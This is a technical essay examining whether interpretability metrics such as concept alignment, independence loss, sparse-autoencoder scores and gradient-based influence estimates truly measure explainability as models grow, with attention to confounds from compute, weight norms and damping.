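The known part *k* is a weighted sum of the vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts, where each weight is the module's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. The discovered part *u* is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The module computes ε by subtraction, so the equation holds whatever *k* and *u* contain. The output layer is linear, so the model's score for each possible word also splits exactly into contributions from *k*, *u* and ε. Even with an exact split, a concept's vector could represent something other than its label.

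Concept loss measures errors in detecting the labelled concepts. The labels apply to passages of about 110 tokens, so the module combines its estimates for individual tokens into a probability that the concept appears at least once (two tokens at 0.5 each give 0.75). The loss compares this probability with the label, averaged over all the concepts. Steerling-8B reaches 0.002, but a low loss is easy to achieve because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. In a held-out sample, the company's annotation model assigned about eight labels per passage. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. The module may detect concepts much better than this predictor, but the reported loss is rounded to three decimals, which is too coarse to tell.

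Concept contribution is the share of each prediction that flows through *k* and *u*. It is calculated by adding absolute values, so contributions that cancel still count in full. If the known concepts add 10 to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, concept contribution is 19/20, or 0.95, even though the concepts' net effect is 1, the same as the remainder's. A model's designers can also set concept contribution directly. When Madsen and colleagues removed the remainder from a model of about 1 billion parameters, concept contribution became 1 by construction, and the model got clearly worse at predicting text.

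Of the other two scores, independence loss measures the overlap between *k* and *u*. Known concept alignment is the only one of the four that training doesn't target directly in the scaling runs. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model judges alignment. The judge and the labels are the same for every model size, so a better judge can't explain the trend. However, the same Mistral model also generated the labels, which may inflate the alignment scores.

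Madsen and colleagues don't report what rating the judge would give to mismatched word lists and labels. A related experiment suggests it would be well above 1. Human raters saw the words most typical of a concept's passages and rated candidate names for the concept from 1 to 5. The library's own labels averaged 3.98, and the names of different concepts with similar-sounding labels averaged 2.72. These raters were not judging concept vectors, so their ratings aren't directly comparable to the judge's, but a rating of 3.77 is less impressive if a wrong label can get 2.7.

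### The fitted curves and their predictions

Guide Labs first fitted each score *m* to training compute *C* alone:

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A* · *C*^(−β)

Here *e* is the level the score approaches with unlimited compute, *A* sets how far away it starts, and β sets how quickly it closes the gap. The sign is plus for scores that should fall and minus for scores that should rise. These curves give the same prediction for every model trained at a given budget, so the company also fitted parameters *P* and training tokens *D* separately:

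*m*(*P*, *D*) = *e* ± (*A*₁ · *P*^(−α) + *A*₂ · *D*^(−β))

The explained variance rises from 49–75% to 62–94%. With around 20 models per architecture, two extra parameters would add about 5 percentage points by chance, so most of the improvement is probably real. However, the rise from 51% to 62% for independence loss in the autoregressive models could easily be due to chance.

The company then used the small diffusion models to predict the scores of Steerling-8B:

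| Score | Better when | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted, but this is true only of the compute-only curve. The measured value is 2.5 times what the fuller formula predicted, and the fuller formula fits the small models much better (94% of variance against 75%). The comparison also depends on the version of Steerling-8B. The measured values come from the model after mid-training, a short extra stage with better data and revised losses. Independence loss was 1.91 before that stage and 2.86 after later instruction tuning, which is worse than either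 prediction.

The alignment prediction, extrapolated over a 250-fold increase in compute, missed by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Such a small error would be unlikely if the judge were erratic or each training run produced an arbitrary score, so it is evidence that the score is reliable. But many quantities that don't measure interpretability also change regularly with size. For example, the concept module's share of the parameters follows a smooth curve that anyone could extrapolate to 8 billion parameters almost without error.

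The fits also don't establish how far alignment can rise. For the diffusion models, the compute-only curve levels off at 3.92, with a 90% interval from about 3.79 to 5, while the fuller formula levels off at 5, the top of the scale.

Treating the four scores as measures of one property has a more basic problem. At a fixed compute budget, concept loss and independence loss improve when Guide Labs trains a larger model on fewer tokens, while alignment improves when it trains a smaller model on more tokens. Guide Labs reasonably presents this as a trade-off for designers, but two measures of the same construct should rank models trained with equal compute in the same order. These scores improve together mainly when compute increases, and many unrelated things also improve with compute.

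### Size, data and the fixed concept library

The concept library has a fixed size, so the module's share of the parameters falls quickly as the main network grows. It is 55% when the main network has 85 million parameters, 26% at 400 million and 12% at 1.5 billion. The smallest model has to fit 33,732 concept vectors into 320 dimensions, while Steerling-8B has 4,096 dimensions. Guide Labs suggests that larger models separate concepts better because they have more room. That may well be right, but the scores would then depend on the ratio of concepts to dimensions, and a small model with a proportionally smaller library might score just as well. The company could test this by varying the size of the library while keeping the model size fixed.

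This explanation works for concept loss and independence loss, which depend mostly on model size. It can't account for much of the alignment trend, because the module's shrinking share depends only on model size, while alignment depends mostly on tokens.

More training data could raise the scores simply by giving each concept's vector more examples to learn from. At about eight labels per passage, a billion tokens contain roughly 2,200 labelled passages for an average concept and far fewer for a rare one. A vector trained on few examples will promote a noisy list of words, and because the judge rates a random sample of concepts, the rare ones count as much as the common ones. The rating would then measure something real, how well the model has learned each vector, but it would only show that vectors improve with more examples, which is a smaller claim than that the model becomes easier to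 understand.

Steerling-8B's alignment rating peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and ended at 3.73, after hundreds of billions more tokens. This doesn't support a simple rule that more data raises alignment. Other training settings also changed during the run, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it does show that those settings can outweigh a large increase in data.

One of those settings provides the best evidence that alignment is a useful measure. During training, the module sometimes replaces its own concept predictions with the true labels, which ties each vector to passages about its concept. Madsen and colleagues trained two models of about 1 billion parameters that differed in this setting. One continued to receive the true labels half the time, and its rating rose to about 3.7. They phased out the true labels for the other, and its rating stalled near 2.6.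 The two models did equally well on text prediction and two capability benchmarks.

This experiment weakens the link between vectors and labels while holding size and capability fixed, which is close to what a validation study should do. The rating fell, as it should if it measures that link. The 1.1-point gap is about as large as the change a 280-fold increase in compute would produce in the diffusion models, where alignment rises by about 0.45 points for each tenfold increase.

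### A score that depends on the size of its vectors

Independence loss has a problem that we can find by reading its formula. Take *M* masked tokens and subtract the average from each coordinate of the known and discovered parts. Put the results in two tables, Φ for the known part and Ψ for the discovered part, with a row for each token and a column for each of the *d* coordinates. The score is

‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (*d*²(*M* − 1))

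where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of ΨᵀΦ pairs one discovered coordinate with one known coordinate and adds up their products over all the tokens. If the two parts are unrelated, positive and negative products mostly cancel, but some noise remains. The expected square of an entry is about (*M* − 1) times the product of the two coordinates' variances. Adding up all *d*² entries and dividing by *d*²(*M* − 1) gives

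expected score ≈ (mean variance of *u*) × (mean variance of *k*)

So the score for unrelated representations isn't zero, and it depends on how large the vectors are. Halving every number in both parts divides each variance by 4 and the score by 16, whether or not the parts overlap. A correlation would remove this dependence by dividing by the variances, but this formula divides only by the number of coordinates and tokens.

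A score of 1.55 could therefore come from two unrelated representations with variances of about 1.24, or from smaller representations that overlap considerably. In the small diffusion models, the score ranges from about 5 to 20. Shrinking both representations by 25% to 47%, depending on the starting score, would lower it to 1.55 without changing how strongly they are correlated.

This calculation shows only what the formula allows, not that the vectors actually shrank. One of the training losses works against shrinkage because it requires the discovered part to match whatever the labelled concepts leave over. The technical report gives neither the sizes of the two parts nor a control with random weights or shuffled labels. A control that needs little compute would pair the known part of one token with the discovered part of another, chosen at random. The resulting score would be that model's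 null baseline, and only the excess over it would indicate overlap.

The paper's own data show how sensitive the score is to training settings. The last fifth of each small training run used a lower learning rate, no true labels and only the most active concepts. During this phase, the diffusion models' score fell by a factor of 3 to 10, while alignment barely changed. Compute explained 14% of the score's variance before this phase and about 80% after it. Keeping fewer discovered concepts could reduce real overlap, but it could also make *u* smaller, and this score can't distinguish the two.

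### The late rise and the steering failure

During the pretraining of Steerling-8B, independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third and peaked around 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two schedules that changed over the same period. The training program hid an increasing share of the words, up to about 80%, and relied more on the module's own predictions. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by plotting the schedules over the scores and did not test it separately for independence loss. They did run a test for the decline in general knowledge that began around the midpoint. Continuing with heavy masking left accuracy on MMLU at 28%, while a uniform mix of masking rates raised it to 42%.

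A late checkpoint also failed to steer reliably. To steer the model, the researchers add a concept's vector to the hidden states while it generates text. They tried this with 72 random concepts, and a language model graded each output from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for the quality of the writing:

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
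| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than a prompt did, but it considerably reduced quality. For roughly a third of the concepts, the module did not register the concept at any steering strength. Yet the same model's alignment rating of 3.73 and concept contribution of 0.85 were close to the final 3.77 and 0.88, so an engineer who relied on those scores would have had no warning of the failure.

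This is probably because alignment measures only which words a vector promotes when it goes straight into the output layer. Steering adds the vector earlier, so the layers in between must also process it appropriately. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's training, which never included added concept vectors.

To fix this, they added four short phases to mid-training in which the model practised responding to such vectors. In a smaller experiment, mid-training without this practice had already raised the concept grade from 1.072 to 1.208, and practice raised it to 1.244. Practice improved quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139. So their explanation seems right about the damage to the writing, but other changes account for most of the gain in expressing concepts.

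The repair also makes the alignment score harder to interpret. One of the new losses rewards the model for producing a concept's characteristic words when it receives the concept's vector, which is very close to what the judge rates. Since the rating was already 3.73 before the repair, the new loss probably contributed little to the final 3.77. But if a future model used this loss throughout training, its alignment score would no longer be independent of its training objectives.

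### Larger autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders also reports better scores at larger sizes, but the size is usually the autoencoder's. Researchers can train autoencoders with a few thousand or several million features on the same language model. A trend across these autoencoders concerns how well we can explain that one model, so it isn't evidence about whether larger language models are easier to explain.

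In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao et al. (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on models from the GPT-4 family, including one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Their autoencoders keep only the *k* most active features for each token. Reconstruction error fell predictably as the total number of features increased. But when they held *k* fixed and moved to a larger language model, they needed more features to reach the same error. Using the same autoencoder size for every model will therefore tend to make larger models look harder to explain, while enlarging the autoencoder along with the model could produce a trend in either direction.

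Gao and colleagues warn that comparing error across autoencoder sizes is unfair, because a larger autoencoder has a looser bottleneck. The choice of which 32 features are active can carry about 234 bits of information with 2,048 features to choose from, and about 650 bits with 16 million. In the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign one to every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with a single active feature but explain nothing.

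"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tests features in several ways, and most results improved with autoencoder size. One test uses 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment, and records how well the single best feature performs on each. The best of many candidates tends to improve as the number of candidates grows, even if the average candidate doesn't. If feature quality were random and normally distributed, the best of 2,048 features would be about 3.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of 131,072 about 4.4. Choosing from more candidates can't be the whole explanation, because the results also improved during training, when the number of features stayed the same. Running the same test on an equal number of random directions at each size would show how much of the size trend comes from having more candidates.

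Gao and colleagues also identify a confound in automated explanation scores. In one of their examples, a feature is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" is too broad, but it scores highly under a method that Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023. That score depends mostly on whether the description covers the cases where the feature is active. Larger autoencoders have more specific features, so this error gets worse as they grow.

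The usual measure of how well an autoencoder preserves a model's behaviour can also be misleading. Researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compare the loss in performance with the loss from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero harms performance so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-feature autoencoder preserves 98.2% of GPT-4's performance by this measure. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much training compute an ordinary model would need to match GPT-4 running on the reconstruction, and they found that it would need 10% of what GPT-4 used.

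### Features with unexplained holes

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 autoencoders on eight metrics and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. The clearest case is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which is trained so that small subsets of its features can reconstruct the activations on their own. It did slightly worse than other designs on the traditional measures but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. This advantage grew with autoencoder size, so ranking designs by reconstruction would have been more misleading for larger autoencoders.

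Part of the reason is *feature absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. The word "pig" should activate both, but training favors using as few active features as possible. The autoencoder can use one fewer by building the mammal information into the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature inactive. The mammal feature then means "mammals except pigs", but nothing about the feature reveals the exception. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words beginning with S that is active on 95% of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

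An auto-interpretability score will hardly drop when a feature for words beginning with S fails to activate on some of them. The description "words beginning with S" fits the active passages perfectly, and the missed words appear only occasionally among the random passages used for comparison. The feature can therefore score highly even though someone using it to detect every S word would miss one in twenty. Karvonen and colleagues observe that automated interpretability often does a poor job of distinguishing autoencoder designs, which may be because it doesn't detect failures like this one.

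*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that wider autoencoders improve both reconstruction and interpretability scores, but lists absorption among the problems that arise as they grow. Another is splitting, where one feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower features in a larger one. Narrow features are often easier to describe, so splitting could raise the average interpretability score while making it harder to find everything the model represents about a topic.

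Larger autoencoders may also combine concepts that smaller ones keep apart, for example by replacing separate features for "French" and "verb" with one for French verbs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that larger autoencoders both find concepts that smaller ones missed and combine concepts, because combining them keeps fewer features active. In its tests on GPT-2 with eight classification datasets, the relation between autoencoder size and accuracy was complex and varied by dataset. Gao and colleagues found that scores generally improved with size on their 61 tasks, using the same family of models, so the trend depends partly on which concepts researchers choose to look for.

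One way to settle such disagreements is to use activations whose true features are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic model built from about 16,000 known features to check whether six of the SAEBench evaluations track an autoencoder's true quality. The known features provide the independent measure of quality that the scaling studies lack. However, the synthetic activations are sparse sums of features by design, and it is still uncertain how closely real language models' activations fit that description.

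## Scores that change with weight norms

Researchers rarely know a language model's true features, but they can still test a metric by comparing its scores on two networks that compute exactly the same function with different weights. A score meant to describe the function should be the same for both. If it isn't, it depends partly on how the network stores the function. Many attribution scores have this dependence, and so does the Guide Labs independence loss, which grows with the size of its vectors.

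Consider a network with one input and two weights:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₂ · max(0, *w*₁*x*)

The max operation, known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights 2 and 3 give *f*(*x*) = 6*x* for every positive *x*, and so do the weights 20 and 0.3.

The *input gradient*, the change in output per unit change in the input, is 6 for both networks. The *parameter gradient* is the list of changes in output per unit change in each weight, which are *w*₂*x* for the first weight and *w*₁*x* for the second. At *x* = 1, the first network's parameter gradient is (3, 2), with a squared norm of 9 + 4 = 13. The second network's is (0.3, 20), with a squared norm of about 400. A metric based on parameter gradients could therefore differ by a factor of about 31 between two networks that give the same output for every input.

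In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to argue against the theory that networks generalize better when the loss is flat around their final weights. Multiplying one ReLU layer by α and dividing the next by α leaves the output unchanged, but it divides the first layer's gradients by α and multiplies the second layer's by α. Curvature changes by the square of these factors, so they could make almost any solution look as sharp as they liked. The same rescaling works on a single neuron, as *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) describes, and on layers with biases. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling can also change the correlation between flatness and generalization arbitrarily. Rescaling can just as easily change a correlation between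 such a score and model size.

This rescaling isn't exact for the smoother functions that many current language models use instead of the ReLU. But attention layers allow exact versions of it. For example, one can double the matrix that produces the value vectors and halve the output matrix.

### Confidence and normalization layers

Multiplying a model's last layer by a positive constant keeps its top answer but changes the probabilities. Suppose the correct answer leads its only rival by 2 in logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), which gives it a probability of 0.88. Doubling the last layer doubles the lead to 4 and raises the probability to 0.98. The input gradient of the lead also doubles, but the input gradient of the probability falls by about two thirds because the probability is now close to 1. So greater confidence can make an attribution score larger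 or smaller, depending on which output the researcher differentiates.

The effect on loss gradients depends on whether the answer is right. In this example, a wrong answer with a lead of 2 has a loss gradient 7.4 times as large as a right answer with the same lead. Doubling both leads raises the ratio to 55. A model's confident mistakes can therefore dominate any score that depends on the size of loss gradients, and more so as confidence increases.

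Layer normalization subtracts the mean of its input and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the input by 10 barely changes the output. It changes at all only because of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weights that feed directly into the normalization can therefore grow tenfold with almost no effect on the model's function, while their gradients shrink about tenfold. In many transformers, several layers add their outputs together before normalization, so all of those outputs would have to grow by the same factor to preserve the function.

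A model with normalization can still be sensitive to weight size, because the layers after the normalization can enlarge the logits. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill et al., 2020) proves that a transformer encoder without biases, followed by a linear classifier, is approximately *2-homogeneous* once its weights are large, meaning that doubling every weight roughly quadruples the logits.

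### Input gradients and the encoding of the input

Rescaling inside the network does not affect input gradients, but a popular variant multiplies them by the input, and this product depends on how the input is encoded. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two handwritten-digit classifiers with identical weights. One received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same images with values from −1 to 0. Different first-layer biases cancelled the shift, so the two networks gave the same answer for every image.

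We can do the same with *f*(*x*) = 6*x*. For a white pixel, *x* = 1 and gradient times input is 6. After the shift, the pixel's value is 0 and the function is 6*x* + 6. The gradient is still 6, but gradient times input is now 0.

Raw gradients passed the test and gradient times input failed. *Integrated gradients*, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, failed with a baseline of zeros. It passed with a black baseline, but only because that baseline moved along with the shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with every baseline they tried.

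Kindermans and colleagues also claim that gradient methods would give different results for networks with different weights but identical outputs for every input. This can't be true of raw input gradients, because identical functions have identical derivatives, as the two-weight example shows.

In a language model, the input to the first layer is a learned vector for each word, so its scale is also arbitrary. If the word vectors double and the next layer compensates, the gradient for each word halves, while gradient times input stays the same. Gradient times input can still change if a constant is added to the word vectors and the next layer compensates.

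### Attention weights

An attention head produces a weighted average of vectors, one for each word it reads:

output = α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₙ*v*ₙ

Attention multiplies each vector *v* by a positive weight α, and the weights add up to 1. A vector close to zero contributes almost nothing whatever its weight, but many researchers have interpreted a large α as a large contribution. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measured the norm of each product α*v* in BERT, an early transformer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia.

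The two measures disagreed most about the marker that separates paragraphs. It receives a lot of attention in many heads, but its vectors are small when its attention weights are large (ρ = −0.69), so it contributes little. This correlation is weaker for commas and periods, and close to zero for ordinary words (−0.06). Rarer words tend to have larger vectors, although attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency. In a translation model, the norms matched source words to their translations more accurately than the attention weights did.

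Taking norms into account improves the score here. The vector *v* includes both the value matrix and the output matrix, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the norm of α*v* unchanged. The norm would still change if everything entering the next normalization layer grew by a common factor, so these norms are safer for comparing words within a layer than for comparing models.

Attention weights also depend on the norms of the query and key matrices. Suppose a head gives two words raw scores of 1 and 0, so their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling both matrices changes the scores to 4 and 0 and the weights to 0.98 and 0.02. A metric that treats concentrated attention as easier to understand would rise, although the head still prefers the same word. In small language models that Merrill and colleagues trained, most heads either attended to about one position or spread attention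 evenly over the whole passage.

### Gradient products between examples

TracIn, a 2020 method, estimates how much a training example influenced a prediction. It multiplies the loss gradients of the training example and the example being predicted, weight by weight, and adds up the products over several checkpoints. For the two-weight networks, these products differ by the same factor of 31.

TracIn's dependence on weight norms can be appropriate. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the prediction at *x* = 1 is too low by 1. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 raises the prediction by 0.013 in the first network and by 0.4 in the second. TracIn's larger product correctly estimates the larger change. Invariance is a fair requirement for scores that describe what a network computes, but training depends on the weights themselves. The norm dependence becomes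 a problem when someone interprets the product as a measure of how closely two examples are related, or compares its size across models.

Gradient norms can also distort scores within a single model, because an example with a very large gradient can appear influential for almost every prediction. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found this in *RelatIF* with influence functions, which refine gradient products by accounting for the loss's curvature. They took the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images and got only 4,869 different images, compared with 50,000 if none had overlapped. These were often outliers or mislabelled images, and the classifier gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. When they divided each influence by a measure of the training image's overall effect on the model, the number of different images rose to 26,430 and the average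 probability to 0.928.

This division changes what the score measures. In a test with a simpler classifier, removing the examples with the highest original scores changed the model about ten times as much as removing those with the highest relative scores. The original score is therefore better for finding examples that disrupt training, and the relative score for finding examples that resemble the case at hand.

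The most common correction is the *cosine*, which divides the gradient product by the norms of both gradients. *Influcoder* (2026), for example, uses it to avoid giving too much weight to examples with large gradients. The cosine removes any factor that multiplies a whole gradient, but not a factor that multiplies one layer's part of it. To see this, take a network with two inputs, *f* = *w*₃ · max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂), and compare the gradients of its output for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1):

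| *w*₁ and *w*₂ | *w*₃ | Gradient product | Cosine | Cosine after per-weight correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.33 |

All three networks compute the same function. The two gradients are perpendicular in the first layer and identical in the second, so the cosine depends on which layer has the larger gradients. Dividing each weight's gradient by its root mean square over both inputs before taking the cosine, as in the last column, cancels the rescaling.

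In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) present TrackStar, which combines a per-weight correction with the cosine. They used it to search for training text behind a model's answers to factual questions, and compared it with TRAK, an earlier method that uses neither step. TRAK scored 0.401 when it searched through 300 distracting sentences and 0.001 when it searched through 19.6 million sentences, on a scale where 1 means that a sentence stating the fact always ranks first. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this failure to the missing cosine step and to TRAK's choice of which output to differentiate.

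They also report that as models grow from 154 million to 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, more of the examples that TrackStar ranks highest state the fact in question. Large individual gradients can't easily explain this, because the cosine removes their size. General capability might, since the three models answered 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of the questions correctly. A sentence that states a fact is unlikely to have much influence on a small model that never learned that fact.

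Even a cosine free of norm effects may measure something unintended, such as whether two questions share a format rather than a subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false or a choice of four letters. After a correction for noise, the cosine between gradients was near 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same kind of format, and near 0 for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. The pattern held in models from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. They also found that when LESS, a cosine-based method, selected training examples to improve performance on a multiple-choice test, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the original pool. Matching the format may well raise a model's test score, as Kim and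 colleagues acknowledge, but examples that match the format need not match the subject.

Researchers can thus choose among many versions of the score, and the choice affects their conclusions. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that no attribution method was best on all their tasks and that results depended on the design of each task's evaluation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

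### Influence functions and damping

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a training example had more weight. Apart from its sign, the usual formula is

influence = *q*ᵀ(*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹*r*

where *q* is the gradient of the output being explained, *r* is the loss gradient of the training example, and *G* is a matrix describing how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The number λ, called *damping*, adds the same amount of curvature in every direction.

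Without damping, rescaling the weights doesn't change the score. If a layer's gradients grow tenfold, its curvature grows a hundredfold, and the two effects cancel exactly. But the undamped formula requires *G* to have an inverse, and in the two-weight network it doesn't. Raising one weight while lowering the other can leave the function unchanged, so that direction has no curvature. Researchers therefore need damping partly because the weights can be rescaled, and damping makes the score depend on scale again.

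With a single training example at *x* = 1 and the same loss as before, the example's influence on its own prediction is *N*/(*N* + λ), where *N* is the squared gradient norm. For λ = 10, the influence is 0.57 for the network with weights 2 and 3, and 0.98 for the one with weights 20 and 0.3. If λ is instead a tenth of the average curvature, the influence is 0.95 for both, because the damping grows with the curvature.

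*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about the units of the loss. With fixed damping, multiplying the loss by a constant changes the result. Setting the damping relative to the data prevents this, but only when the factor is the same for every example. Similarly, damping each layer in proportion to its average curvature protects against rescaling a whole layer but not against rescaling a single neuron.

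### How norms change with training and size

Merrill and colleagues measured the weight norm at 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and faster in later layers. The norm also grew in smaller transformers, and the usual amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) didn't prevent it.

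Merrill and colleagues explain the growth of T5's weight norm geometrically. Each update was nearly perpendicular to the weights, so by the Pythagorean theorem the squared norm grows by about the squared length of each step. When steps are roughly constant in length, the norm grows with the square root of the number of steps. The researchers expect the rate to depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule, so it may not carry over to other models.

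They also found that consecutive checkpoints pointed in almost the same direction, and concluded that the direction of the weights converges. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a random walk in many dimensions also has a norm that grows with the square root of time and consecutive positions that point in almost the same direction, yet its direction never settles. We therefore can't assume that late training mostly increases the norm of weights whose direction has already settled.

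Depth matters as well as width because it can increase parameter gradients even when no layer is unusually large. For *f*(*x*) = 6*x* at *x* = 1, the smallest possible squared gradient norm is 12 with two layers, about 59 with four and about 184 with eight, with the weights balanced each time. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) shows more generally that, in networks with one weight per layer, the curvature of even the flattest solution grows roughly in proportion to depth.

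### Influence estimates in larger networks

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the actual effect of retraining without an example. In small networks trained to classify irises, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width increased from 8 to 50. The correlation also fell with depth, while the curvature of the loss rose.

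For one of these networks, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The version without weight decay had a curvature matrix with no inverse, so damping was added to that version only, and the comparison therefore changes both weight decay and damping. Weight decay may help partly because it removes the freedom to rescale the weights. Among all pairs of weights that give 6*x*, it favours the balanced pair.

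The larger image classifiers were less consistent. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 in one with 44,000, and 0.22 in the much larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation fell more gradually, and three of the five networks did better without weight decay.

Measurement invariance fails if influence estimates become less accurate as networks grow, but the criterion, the measured effect of removing a training example, also becomes less reliable. When Basu and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the validation procedures for this reason in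 *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) and noted that the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

### Influence and abstraction in language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim about influence and model size in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They compared four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, usually searching at least 10 million training passages for the ones that most influenced a given answer. The top passages tended to share words with the answer in the smallest model and to share the answer's theme in the largest.

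One example is a joke answer in which Justin Bieber is the prime minister of Canada and Nickelback is the official government band. The smallest model's top 50 passages all contained words from the answer, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's were political satire, fake news and parodies.

The scores themselves fell with model size in all five examples for which Grosse and colleagues print them for both models:

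| Answer being explained | Score, 810 million parameters | Score, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bieber as prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| AI refuses a trade between its modules | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| Arithmetic word problem | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| Computer code for binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| How inflation is measured | 0.122 | 0.055 |

A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Larger models may have lower scores because they depend less on individual documents, but the scores could also be lower because larger models predict text better, and words that a model already expects have smaller loss gradients. The table is also only a rough guide to the trend because the printed passages weren't always the top-ranked ones.

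The claim about abstraction is more secure because it relies on the ranking of passages within each model, and multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. Grosse and colleagues also set each layer's damping to a tenth of its average curvature, which protects the ranking from whole-layer rescaling. They did not divide by the size of each passage's gradient, so unusual passages could still rank too high. But they filtered out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few words, because these often seemed irrelevant.

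Other parts of the method are also harder to compare across model sizes. For the largest models, the method uses an additional approximation of the curvature to save memory. The accuracy check on language models used only the 810-million-parameter model, where influence estimates agreed better with the reference calculation than plain gradient products did. The reference calculation trains the model a little further with extra weight on one passage, while penalizing how far the weights move. This penalty also depends on the scale of the weights, so agreement with the reference can't rule out norm effects.

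Grosse and colleagues also translated two of the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish. English passages had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model and progressively more in larger ones. General growth in the scores probably doesn't explain this, because the scores in the table fell. However, this result is not fully independent of the first one. The researchers chose the top ten English passages separately for each model, and passages that rank highly because they share English words will lose their influence when the words change.

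*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also raises the concern that one example's effect is spread so thinly over a large model's parameters that it becomes hard to separate from noise. Researchers can now at least test the claim about abstraction on larger models, since *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that gradient-based attribution has reached models with 70 billion parameters.

### Possible and actual confounds

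If a metric fails an invariance test, weight norms could have produced its trend with model size, but the test doesn't show that they did. Training may never produce networks as unbalanced as the one with weights 20 and 0.3. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* reports that gradient descent starting near a very sharp solution moves along the valley of equivalent solutions until it reaches a flat enough point. The norms in a given model family may also differ too little to matter, or differ in a direction that would have hidden the trend.

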